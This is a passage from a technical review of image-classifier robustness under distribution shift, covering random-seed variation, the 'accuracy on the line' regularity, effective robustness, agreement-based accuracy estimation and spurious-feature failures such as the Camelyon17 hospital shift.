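The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varies more than 20 times as much between seeds on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 seeds would differ by about half a point on the ordinary test set and by about 11 points on pixelated images. Changes in brightness cause hardly any extra variation, so the importance of the seed depends heavily on the kind of shift. For the BiT networks, pretraining on 300 million images raised accuracy everywhere but did not remove the variation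 between seeds. Their figures probably understate this variation, because pretraining, which used most of the data, ran only once.

The networks' predictions also differ more on shifted data. On average, two of the ResNet-50 networks give different labels to 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. The error rate also rises, from 24% on ImageNet to 74% on ObjectNet, so disagreement stays at about two-thirds of the error rate. Two networks that are both wrong can also give different wrong labels, which counts as disagreement but has no effect on accuracy. The 51% figure means that the prediction for a particular picture depends heavily on the seed, but it is poor evidence that some seeds are better than others.

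### Is the variation only sampling noise?

Sampling noise explains most of the seed-to-seed variation on an ordinary test set, but it cannot explain the variation on images altered by pixelation, contrast changes or motion blur. At 19.7% accuracy on 50,000 pixelated images, the standard error is 0.18 points, while the observed standard deviation between seeds is 2.4 points, about 13 times larger.

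The ObjectNet result is less clear-cut. An ImageNet network can be scored on roughly 18,000 ObjectNet images, which gives a standard error of about 0.33 points, more than the observed 0.2. But the standard error formula overstates the noise between networks tested on the same images.

D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the networks' accuracies differed by more than chance. The test redistributes the errors on each image at random among the networks, so an image that 30 of the 50 networks got wrong still has 30 errors, but they are assigned to random networks. This removes any lasting difference in quality between networks. If the real accuracies vary more than almost all of the reshuffled ones, some networks are systematically better. On ObjectNet, only 0.2% of reshuffles produced as much variation as the real networks showed for ResNet-50, and less than 0.1%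 did for BiT. On the ordinary ImageNet test set, the figures were 20% and 47%, so noise alone could explain the variation there.

Jordan reached the same conclusion with 1,000 ResNet-18 networks, which were 71.0% accurate on average, and also measured the size of the effect. If eᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong, independent errors on n images would produce a variance between networks of

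(1/n²) Σᵢ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

Subtracting this from the observed variance leaves the variance due to real differences, apart from a factor of n/(n − 1) that hardly matters here. On the ordinary ImageNet test set, the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points, but the standard deviation due to real differences was only 0.034. The latter was 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2 (a close replication of ImageNet), 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R (a collection of artistic renditions) and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch.

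These differences are real but modest. Jordan estimates that 50 training runs will include, on average, one pair that differs by more than a point on ImageNet-Sketch. Someone choosing between two architectures that are five points apart on drawings could ignore the seed there, but not on pixelated images.

Jordan considers the cause unknown, but finds that the results fit a theory that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed for logistic regression, a much simpler classifier. If a feature never occurs in the training data, training leaves the weights attached to it at their random starting values. Those weights have no effect until the feature appears in shifted data.

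### Why test accuracy cannot pick the right seed

D'Amour and colleagues found little evidence that the network with the highest test accuracy also does best on shifted data. For every corruption they report, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images included zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for the ResNet-50 networks, with an interval that also included zero, and 0.47 for the BiT networks, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71.

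However, 50 networks are too few to show much. When only the seed varies, most of the variation in measured test accuracy is noise, which weakens any correlation. On Jordan's figures, the standard deviation of true accuracy is only 29% of the observed standard deviation (0.034/0.118). Even if true accuracy on ordinary and shifted images were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would be expected to be at most 0.29. With 50 networks, a correlation has to be about 0.28 to differ significantly from zero, so D'Amour and colleagues could easily have missed a perfect relationship.

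Across Jordan's 1,000 networks, the correlation between accuracy on the ordinary test set and on ImageNet-Sketch was below 0.1 in absolute value. After correcting for noise, the underlying correlation is probably below 0.4. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch also had essentially no correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet. The one clear relationship was between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which both contain many drawings, and even there accuracy on one set explained only 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other. A seed that does well on one kind of shifted data is therefore not generally robust.

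All of these networks have nearly the same test accuracy. When test accuracies differ by many points, the more accurate networks usually do better on shifted data too. *Predicting is not Understanding* concludes that we cannot select models for shifted data by their performance on ordinary data "without additional assumptions". In the seed experiments, no such assumption is available.

### Retinal cameras and skin types

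D'Amour and colleagues ran two medical experiments, each with ten networks that differed only in their random seed. In the first, the networks were trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The test set included photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training set. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.

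AUC varied more between seeds on images from the new camera than on the ordinary test set. A smaller sample of images would also produce more variation, so D'Amour and colleagues compared the two standard deviations with a test that accounts for sample size. They differed by 2.47 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The result comes from only ten networks and one new camera.

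The second experiment is weaker. The networks identified skin conditions from photographs, and their accuracy varied more between seeds for particular skin types than it did overall. It varied most noticeably for two skin types with 437 and 798 test cases, about 11% and 20% of the total. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, present this as similar to the camera result.

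Accuracy varies more on small groups, even when all the networks are equally good. If errors are independent and a group's images are about as difficult as the rest, the standard deviation of accuracy on a group that makes up a share q of the test set is 1/√q times that on the whole set. For these two groups the factors are 3.1 and 2.3. Only variation well beyond these factors would be evidence of real differences between seeds. Laypeople estimated the skin types from photographs, so some cases are probably in the wrong group. Sanchez and colleagues think variation within subgroups may remain substantial on larger medical test sets, but they have not tested this.

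### Results from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent effect is in certified robustness, the share of images for which software can prove that no pixel change below a given size would alter the network's label. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* compares ten small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their test accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but their certified robustness at one size of pixel change averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

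Accuracy varied less than robustness partly because Le and Cao, who ran the experiment, stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% on the test set. The variation in robustness is still far too large to be noise. They checked 100 images per network, which gives a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, and networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50.

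In one of the same paper's tests, detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, noise may be enough to explain the variation in certified robustness. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six sizes of pixel change, and the standard error for 100 images is 4 to 5 points. Only at the largest pixel change was the standard deviation, 11.8 points, clearly larger than the standard error.

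*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found a pattern in speech recognition similar to the one in image networks. The standard deviation of word error rate between seeds was 1.1% of the average on easy familiar recordings, 4.7% on harder familiar ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, a collection from a different source. The seed that scored best on familiar recordings was the worst on Common Voice. With so few seeds, that reversal could be a coincidence, but the growth in variation is less likely to be one.

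Even on ordinary data, equally accurate networks can classify individual cases differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that up to about half of the test cases receive conflicting labels from models of similar accuracy. A case counts as conflicting if even one model's label differs, so this figure is much higher than the disagreement between a typical pair. The paper identifies the initial weights as the main source of disagreement. Jordan, however, found that in long CIFAR-10 training runs, changing any one random factor, such as image order, produced as much variation in accuracy as changing all of them. Training length may explain why the findings differ, since in Jordan's shorter runs a single factor produced less variation than all of them together.

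Networks with equal test accuracy can also differ in how well they detect images of classes absent from their training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained with different recipes, on this task. Neither accuracy nor calibration on ordinary data reliably predicted how well they did.

The clearest negative result is older and comes from tabular data rather than images. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports 45 training runs with different seeds, covering five types of model and three datasets on topics such as food stamps and high blood pressure. The confidence intervals for different seeds overlapped in all but four cases, on both ordinary and shifted data. Checking for overlap is a crude test that would miss differences of a few tenths of a point, but it would probably have detected variation as large as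 that on pixelated images.

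## When test accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data

Published networks often differ by several points in test accuracy, far more than networks that differ only in their random seed. On many kinds of shifted data, the network with the higher test accuracy is also more accurate, and a simple formula predicts by how much.

### Repeating the collection of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In their 2019 paper, Recht and colleagues tested about 30 published CIFAR-10 classifiers and 67 ImageNet classifiers on new test sets they had collected. Every classifier lost accuracy, between 3 and 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 10 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking by accuracy hardly changed.

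| Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16, 14 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23, 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31, 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4, 1 |
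| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64, 64 |

The change at the top of the ImageNet ranking means little because PNASNet and NASNet-A both score 72.2% on the new images. With 10,000 images, each score is uncertain by about 0.9 points either way.

Straight lines fit the results well. In percentage points, new accuracy is about 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 on ImageNet.

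Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, so the reported progress carried over to new images. Researchers had tuned networks against the same test images for almost ten years. If the progress had been specific to those images, the later, more heavily tuned networks would have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much reuse did so little harm. Researchers may in effect use the test set sparingly, as in the Ladder, a competition scheme that limits what entrants learn from it. Or the networks that people actually train may be too alike for tuning to exploit the quirks of a test set. The experiment gives little reason to prefer either explanation. It also doesn't rule out that tuning lowered every network's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount, which would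 leave their order unchanged.

Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from how the collectors selected images. Crowd workers picked out the photographs that showed a given class from grids of 48 candidates. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of candidates. The main version roughly matched the original images' selection frequency, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. With a minimum frequency of 0.7 it fell by 3.2 points, and with only the most frequently selected images it rose by 2.1. All three versions had manually checked labels, and in all three the new accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones. The models' ranking barely changed between versions, although their average accuracy differed by about 14 points.

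Even the main version was probably harder than its makers intended. About ten workers judged each candidate, so the measured frequencies are noisy, and images from a mediocre pool with high measured frequencies tend to have slightly lower true ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again and corrected for this kind of bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. The size of the drop is therefore poor evidence of how fragile the networks are, but the finding that they keep the same order of accuracy does not depend on it.

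### Accuracy on the line

A re-collected test set is a mild shift. In 2021, Miller and colleagues asked whether the same regularity holds for stronger shifts. They trained classifiers on one distribution, tested each on ordinary and shifted images, and plotted the two accuracies against each other for more than 3,000 models. They called the pattern "accuracy on the line".

The plots use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value that has a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%.

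Raw percentages cannot follow a straight line over their whole range. On Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 line, for example, a classifier with 43% test accuracy would get every new image wrong, which is far worse than guessing. Raw slopes are also misleading about robustness. The slope of this line, 1.69, suggests that better networks suffer much less from the shift. But *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a probit slope of 0.84 for the same pair of test sets, so the apparent advantage comes largely from the way percentages bunch up near 100%.

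The table gives R² for some of Miller and colleagues' fits on the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Trained on | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, shrunken ImageNet photographs | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
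| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later satellite images, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New camera traps, pretrained networks | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New camera traps, trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10.2 and several other shifts, nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and kernel machines fall on the same line as convolutional networks and vision transformers. In three separate experiments on CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues also changed model size and optimisation settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the images. These changes moved networks along the line and hardly ever off it, with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment. A half-trained ResNet should therefore be about as accurate on CIFAR-10.2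 as a fully trained but weaker method with the same test accuracy.

Training on other data sometimes changes the relationship between test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. When Miller and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained networks further on CIFAR-10 or satellite images, the networks stayed on the usual line, with higher accuracy on both test sets. On camera-trap photographs, they followed a different line. ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 with no further training lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 than the usual line predicts. This is consistent with the idea that part of the usual loss comes from learning patterns specific to CIFAR-10. The networks still lost some accuracy, so the CIFAR-10.2 images are probably also harder for current networks.

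Some shifts show no clear linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data, such as the new hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS and Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. Even when the overall trend is strong, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that it can hide large groups of shifted images on which models with higher test accuracy do worse.

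All these experiments test a trained classifier on new images of the classes it was trained on. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether architectures keep the same accuracy ranking when retrained on quite different data. They chose 1,000 classes that do not occur in ImageNet and collected 1,000 web images for each by matching captions, with no human labelling. They trained nine architectures from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to recent convolutional networks and a vision transformer, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracies were about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine ranked in the same order. This supports using ImageNet to choose an architecture to retrain, but does not show how accurate any of the trained networks would be on images from a new camera.

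### Effective robustness

When test accuracy predicts shifted accuracy this well, a good score on shifted data may show only that a network is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore fit a curve β to networks trained in the standard way, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each test accuracy. The effective robustness of a network f is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

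ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_test(f))

In an invented example, the line that predicts shifted accuracy from test accuracy has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.5 on the probit scale. A test accuracy of 95% has a probit value of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.980, so the predicted accuracy on the shifted images is Φ(0.980), or about 83.7%. A network with 95% test accuracy that scores 88% on those images has an effective robustness of about 4.3 points, the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy.

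A network with higher effective robustness can still be the worse choice. On the same line, a network with 90% test accuracy should score 74.3% on shifted data. If it scores 80%, its effective robustness is 5.7 points, which is higher than the first network's, but its accuracy on shifted data is 8 points lower.

Miller and colleagues describe an extreme case of this. If a ten-class network lies exactly on the line, with 95% test accuracy and 83.7% shifted accuracy, replacing a random half of its answers with random guesses lowers these to 52.5% and 46.8%. The line predicts only 32.9% shifted accuracy for a network with 52.5% test accuracy, so the altered network has 14 points of effective robustness. To exclude such cases, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a training method produces compared with the same network without it. A useful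 method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

Few methods in a collection of 204 ImageNet networks raised accuracy on shifted data both in absolute terms and beyond what ordinary test accuracy predicts. Networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful pixel changes beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 points (their effective robustness) on a video test that scores the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames. But the training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points (a relative robustness of −8.5). On re-collected test sets, ObjectNet and still frames from videos, the networks that beat the prediction were mainly those trained on far more images, and their gains were small. Three of the best beat it by 1.1 to 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images fell 0.2 points short. Changing the architecture improved accuracy on shifted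 data little beyond what higher test accuracy would predict.

### Wide and narrow comparisons

The same invented line shows how a strong trend can coexist with underspecification. It predicts 39.3% accuracy on shifted data for a network with 60% test accuracy and 83.7% for one with 95%, a gap of 44 points. For a network with 94% test accuracy, it predicts 81.6%, only 2.1 points below the prediction for the network with 95%.

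Suppose each network's actual accuracy on shifted data varies around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points, because of its random seed or anything else that test accuracy doesn't capture. The difference between two networks then has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. The first pair's predicted gap of 44 points is more than 15 times as large, so chance will practically never reverse their order. The second pair's predicted gap is 0.74 standard deviations, so the network with the higher test accuracy is better on shifted data only about 77% of the time.

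R² depends heavily on the range of test accuracies in a plot. If they are spread evenly from 60% to 95%, this line and this scatter give an R² of about 0.98 (computed on the percentages themselves). If only the networks between 94% and 95% are included, R² drops to about 0.08, although neither those networks nor the shift has changed. Miller and colleagues' collections range from weak classical methods to strong networks, which helps to produce R² values such as 0.997. Someone choosing between the two best candidates needs to know the scatter in percentage points, which R² does not give.

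For mild shifts the scatter can be small. Mania and Sra (*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, 2020) analysed 66 of Recht and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers and reported that none lay more than about 1 point from the probit line for ImageNet-V2. If the scatter had a standard deviation of 0.5 points instead of 2, test accuracy would order the 94% and 95% networks correctly more than 99% of the time.

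Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts like this one, a single curve predicts shifted accuracy from test accuracy to within 1 point for every classifier trained in the standard way on the original data. If so, the curve correctly ranks any two classifiers whose predicted accuracies differ by more than 2 points. No such curve can exist for ImageNet's pixelated images, because the accuracies of fifty ResNet-50 networks on them had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, even though the networks had almost equal test accuracy. The difference in test accuracy needed to rank two networks reliably therefore depends on the shift.

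### Why accuracies might fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer the simplest explanation, as an illustration more than a theory. Suppose each classifier has a single skill s, each image has a single difficulty τ, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation v, accuracy works out as

Φ((s − m)/√(v² + 1))

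On the probit scale, this is a straight-line function of s, so accuracies on two test sets are straight-line functions of each other. A harder test set lowers the line, and one with more varied difficulty flattens it. The linear relationship depends on one number being enough to describe a classifier. If one network recognises cows by shape and another by the grass behind them, a single measure of skill can't capture how each would do on cows in a zoo.

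Mania and Sra replace the assumption of a single skill with two premises they can check. The first is that classifiers are similar, in the sense that a less accurate classifier is rarely right on an image that a more accurate one gets wrong. If classifiers with 70% and 80% accuracy made their errors independently, this would happen on 14% of images. Among the 66 ImageNet classifiers, it happened on less than 9% of images for every pair, and on less than 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs.

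In the ideal case, a more accurate classifier gets right every image that a less accurate one gets right. With classifiers A, B and C at 60%, 70% and 80% test accuracy, B's lead over A then consists of the 10% of images that B and C get right and A gets wrong. C's lead over B consists of another 10% that only C gets right. If the shift makes both groups grow or shrink by the same factor, both leads change by that factor, and the three classifiers stay on a straight line when accuracy on the shifted data is plotted against test accuracy.

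The second premise is that the bands change by similar factors. For every group of three classifiers, Mania and Sra checked each pattern of right and wrong answers except all right and all wrong, about 275,000 cases in total. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the share of images with a given pattern changed by a factor between 0.69 and 1.38, with a margin of less than one percentage point.

Both premises are necessary. Without the first, a shift no larger than the one to ImageNet-V2 could change the accuracies of A, B and C from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts A ahead of B. Without the second, one band could grow from 10% to 40% while the other vanished, giving accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%, so B and C tie.

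Mania and Sra calculate that, if both premises hold and the weaker classifier is right where the stronger one is wrong on a realistic 5% of images, three such classifiers lie within 4.2 points of some straight line. This bound rules out large departures from a line, but it is much looser than the 1-point scatter on the probit scale. Their argument also doesn't show that the probit scale is special, since two straight segments fit the raw accuracies almost as well. We can't use it to predict accuracy under a new shift, because checking the second premise requires labelled shifted images. Mania and Sra also don't explain why classifiers are so similar.

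Miller and colleagues instead start from a model of the data. It has two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and an image x is a list of d numbers scattered around yμ with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx, the weighted sum of the image's numbers. For images of class 1, this sum follows a bell curve with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probit of the classifier's accuracy is therefore θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖).

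The shift rescales the class centre by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the centre a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new centre αμ + βΔ and the new spread γσ gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + βθᵀΔ/(γσ‖θ‖)

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the push. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is typically of order 1/√d. With 100,000 dimensions and β/(γσ) equal to 0.5, it stays below 0.005 with 95% probability, so test accuracy determines shifted accuracy almost exactly.

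The Gaussian model assumes that a shift moves the data in a way unrelated to what the classifier learned. Moving cows from grass to a zoo breaks this assumption because it changes the background, which some networks use to recognise cows. Pretraining can also break it, in a helpful way, if the extra data contain information about the shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data is so common because popular benchmarks leave out shifts in misleading features. The Gaussian model also predicts that the line breaks down when a shift changes how pixel values vary together, which may be why Gaussian noise is an exception. The model does not account for the intercept, because its line always maps 50% to 50%. Baek and colleagues'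 fits on six real shifts have intercepts between −0.16 and −0.31.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Finding the line that relates accuracy on ordinary images to accuracy on images from a new hospital or camera requires labelled images from the new source, and a developer who had those could measure accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues found a method that partly avoids the need for labels. It uses the agreement between two networks, which is the share of images to which they give the same label, right or wrong. When accuracy on ordinary and shifted data followed a line (with an R² of at least 0.95 as a rough cut-off), so did agreement between pairs of networks, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For FMoW-WILDS, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. When accuracy followed no clear line, as on Camelyon17-WILDS, agreement didn't either.

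In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Collect several networks and measure how often each pair agrees on ordinary images and on unlabelled shifted images.
2. Convert these agreements to the probit scale and fit a line. If the fit is poor, stop.
3. Put a network's ordinary test accuracy into the same line to estimate its accuracy on the shifted images.

If the pairs gave the invented line from earlier, a network with 95% test accuracy would have an estimated accuracy of 83.7% on the shifted data. Because the line slopes upward, this simple version ranks the networks exactly as test accuracy does. It also estimates how much accuracy they will lose, and gives a warning when the line is missing.

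Baek and colleagues report average errors of at most 2 points on shifts where agreement follows a line. The accuracy and agreement lines don't always match so well. On CIFAR-10.2 the slopes were 0.768 and 0.839, a statistically significant difference. For a network with 95% test accuracy, the accuracy line gives 83.6% and the agreement line 87.6%, so using the agreement line instead would overestimate accuracy by 4 points. The match also seems specific to neural networks. Random forests and other older methods can share the accuracy line, but their agreement follows a different line.

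Agreement between two networks need not track their accuracy, because both can give the same wrong answer. Two networks that identify cows by grass will agree about most animals in a zoo and mislabel many of them. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds this pattern in experiments with misleading features, where accuracies follow a curved, moon-shaped band and agreement follows another band above it. An accuracy estimate based on agreement would then be too high on the kind of shift where a developer most needs a warning.

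*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test of such estimators. It applied ten methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, two of them text, and measured the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy. A value of 1 means that the estimates rank the models correctly, and a negative value means that they tend to reverse the order. The table compares Baek and colleagues' agreement method with average thresholded confidence, which sets a confidence threshold using ordinary images and estimates accuracy as the share of shifted images above it. The last column counts how many of the ten methods exceeded 0.7, which Yu and colleagues treat as effective.

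| Shifted data | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.991 | 0.951 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.933 | 0.933 | 4 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 0.859 | 0.964 | 4 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | −0.637 | 0.296 | 2 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, women who are ill | −0.530 | 0.052 | 1 |

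Agreement exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. Yu and colleagues conclude that current estimators handle synthetic corruptions well and generally fail on natural shifts, but their results are more mixed. Only four methods were effective on the synthetic corruptions in ImageNet-C, while nine were effective on NICO++, a collection of photographs with changed backgrounds. Earlier papers often reported correlations above 0.95, but some compared only models with the same architecture, which is easier. The benchmark did not include plain test accuracy among its ten methods, so it cannot show whether any of them ranks models better than the ordinary test set does.

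The estimators did worst on groups for which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In the CelebA collection of faces, most blond people in the training images are women, and networks confidently label blond men as not blond. None of the ten estimators was effective there. Yu and colleagues then divided another collection, PACS, by object class, which also produces small groups but without a strong misleading cue. Four of the five estimators they tried had average correlations of about 0.75 or higher, so the failures on CelebA seem to be due more to the misleading cue than to the division into groups.

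## When test accuracy hides or reverses the ranking

When researchers plot accuracy on shifted data against test accuracy, a rising line is only one of the possible patterns. Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on a range of datasets and found four patterns. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, reported a fifth, a falling line.

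| Pattern | Likely cause | Value of test accuracy for choosing a network |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | A mild shift, where what helps on ordinary images also helps on shifted ones | High |
| Vertical line | Underspecification: networks reach the same test accuracy with different features, and only some of these survive the shift | None |
| Flat line at low accuracy | A shift so severe that almost nothing the networks learned carries over | None, since every network fails |
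| No clear trend | Underspecification on a harder task, where networks also differ in test accuracy | Little |
| Falling line | Misspecification: features that raise test accuracy mislead on shifted data | Harmful |

Misspecification is close to what D'Amour and colleagues call structural mismatch, where a larger ordinary test set only makes the wrong choice more certain.

### One stable and one spurious feature

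A small linear example can produce several of these patterns. Suppose two classes are equally common, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A stable feature s equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, on every distribution. A spurious feature c equals my plus independent noise of the same size, where m is 1 on the training distribution but may change elsewhere. A classifier predicts the sign of s + wc, so w is the weight it gives to the spurious feature. For images of class 1, this sum has mean 1 + wm and standard deviation √(1 + w²), so the classifier's accuracy is

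Φ((1 + wm)/√(1 + w²))

| Weight w | Test accuracy (m = 1) | Cue weaker (m = 0.5) | Cue useless (m = 0) | Cue reversed (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 86.2% | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

Both features are equally informative on the training distribution, so the best weight for the cue is 1. Increasing the weight from 0 to 1 raises test accuracy by 8 points, but it lowers accuracy on the shifted data by 34 points if the cue reverses there. If the cue only becomes weaker, accuracy on the shifted data rises at first and then falls as test accuracy continues to rise.

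The pattern also depends on which classifiers are plotted. Classifiers with w = 0.5 and w = 2 both have a test accuracy of 91.0%, but when the cue reverses, the first scores 67.3% and the second 32.7%. Plotting only those two would give a vertical line. Plotting classifiers with weights between 1 and 2 would give a rising line, because reducing the weight from 2 to 1 improves both accuracies.

Teney and colleagues prove a related theorem for linear regression. Adding a spurious feature to a model lowers its loss on the training distribution, but raises its loss on the shifted distribution if the noise in that feature changes enough between the two.

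### Tumour detection in a new hospital

The best-known real case is Camelyon17-WILDS, where networks detect tumour in patches of lymph-node tissue and the shifted data come from a hospital absent from training. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% test accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained high when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds do not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make test accuracy a better predictor of accuracy at the new hospital. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

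A model's score can also differ from one new hospital to another. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, scored 96.6% on ordinary test patches, but 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at another.

The 85,054 patches from the second of those hospitals are far from independent. The whole collection comes from 50 slides, an average of ten per hospital, and patches from one slide share their stain and much of their tissue. The standard error is therefore larger than the 0.16 points that independent patches would give. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by replacing most of the distinct images with altered copies of a few. Doing this to the test set increased the variation on shifted data much more than doing it to the training set. Part of the spread on Camelyon17 may therefore come from having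 so few slides. The networks did fail on those slides, but their exact ranking might not hold at a third hospital.

Batch normalisation is another possible cause. This common type of layer rescales each feature using its mean and spread. During training it calculates these from the current batch of images, and afterwards it uses averages stored from training. If a new hospital's stain changes the features, the stored averages no longer fit. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) attributes a large part of the drop on Camelyon17 to batch normalisation rather than to the shifted images themselves, and therefore considers the dataset less interesting for comparing methods.

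In *Counterbalancing Teacher* (2022), however, a DenseNet-121 scored 70.3% at the new hospital with batch normalisation and 72.0% without it, while the reported spread fell from ±6.4 points to ±0.9. On these figures, batch normalisation causes most of the variation between runs but very little of the drop. The two findings may be compatible because the layer can also help if it recalculates its averages from the new hospital's patches. That would cancel some of the difference in stain, which removing the layer would not do.

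Correcting the stain itself is a more direct remedy. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, a study of how input representation affects performance on shifted data, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) converted the stain of Camelyon17 patches before giving them to the network. Across their experiments, the right representation improved performance on shifted data but left it essentially unchanged on ordinary data, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the benefit.

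### More training, lower accuracy

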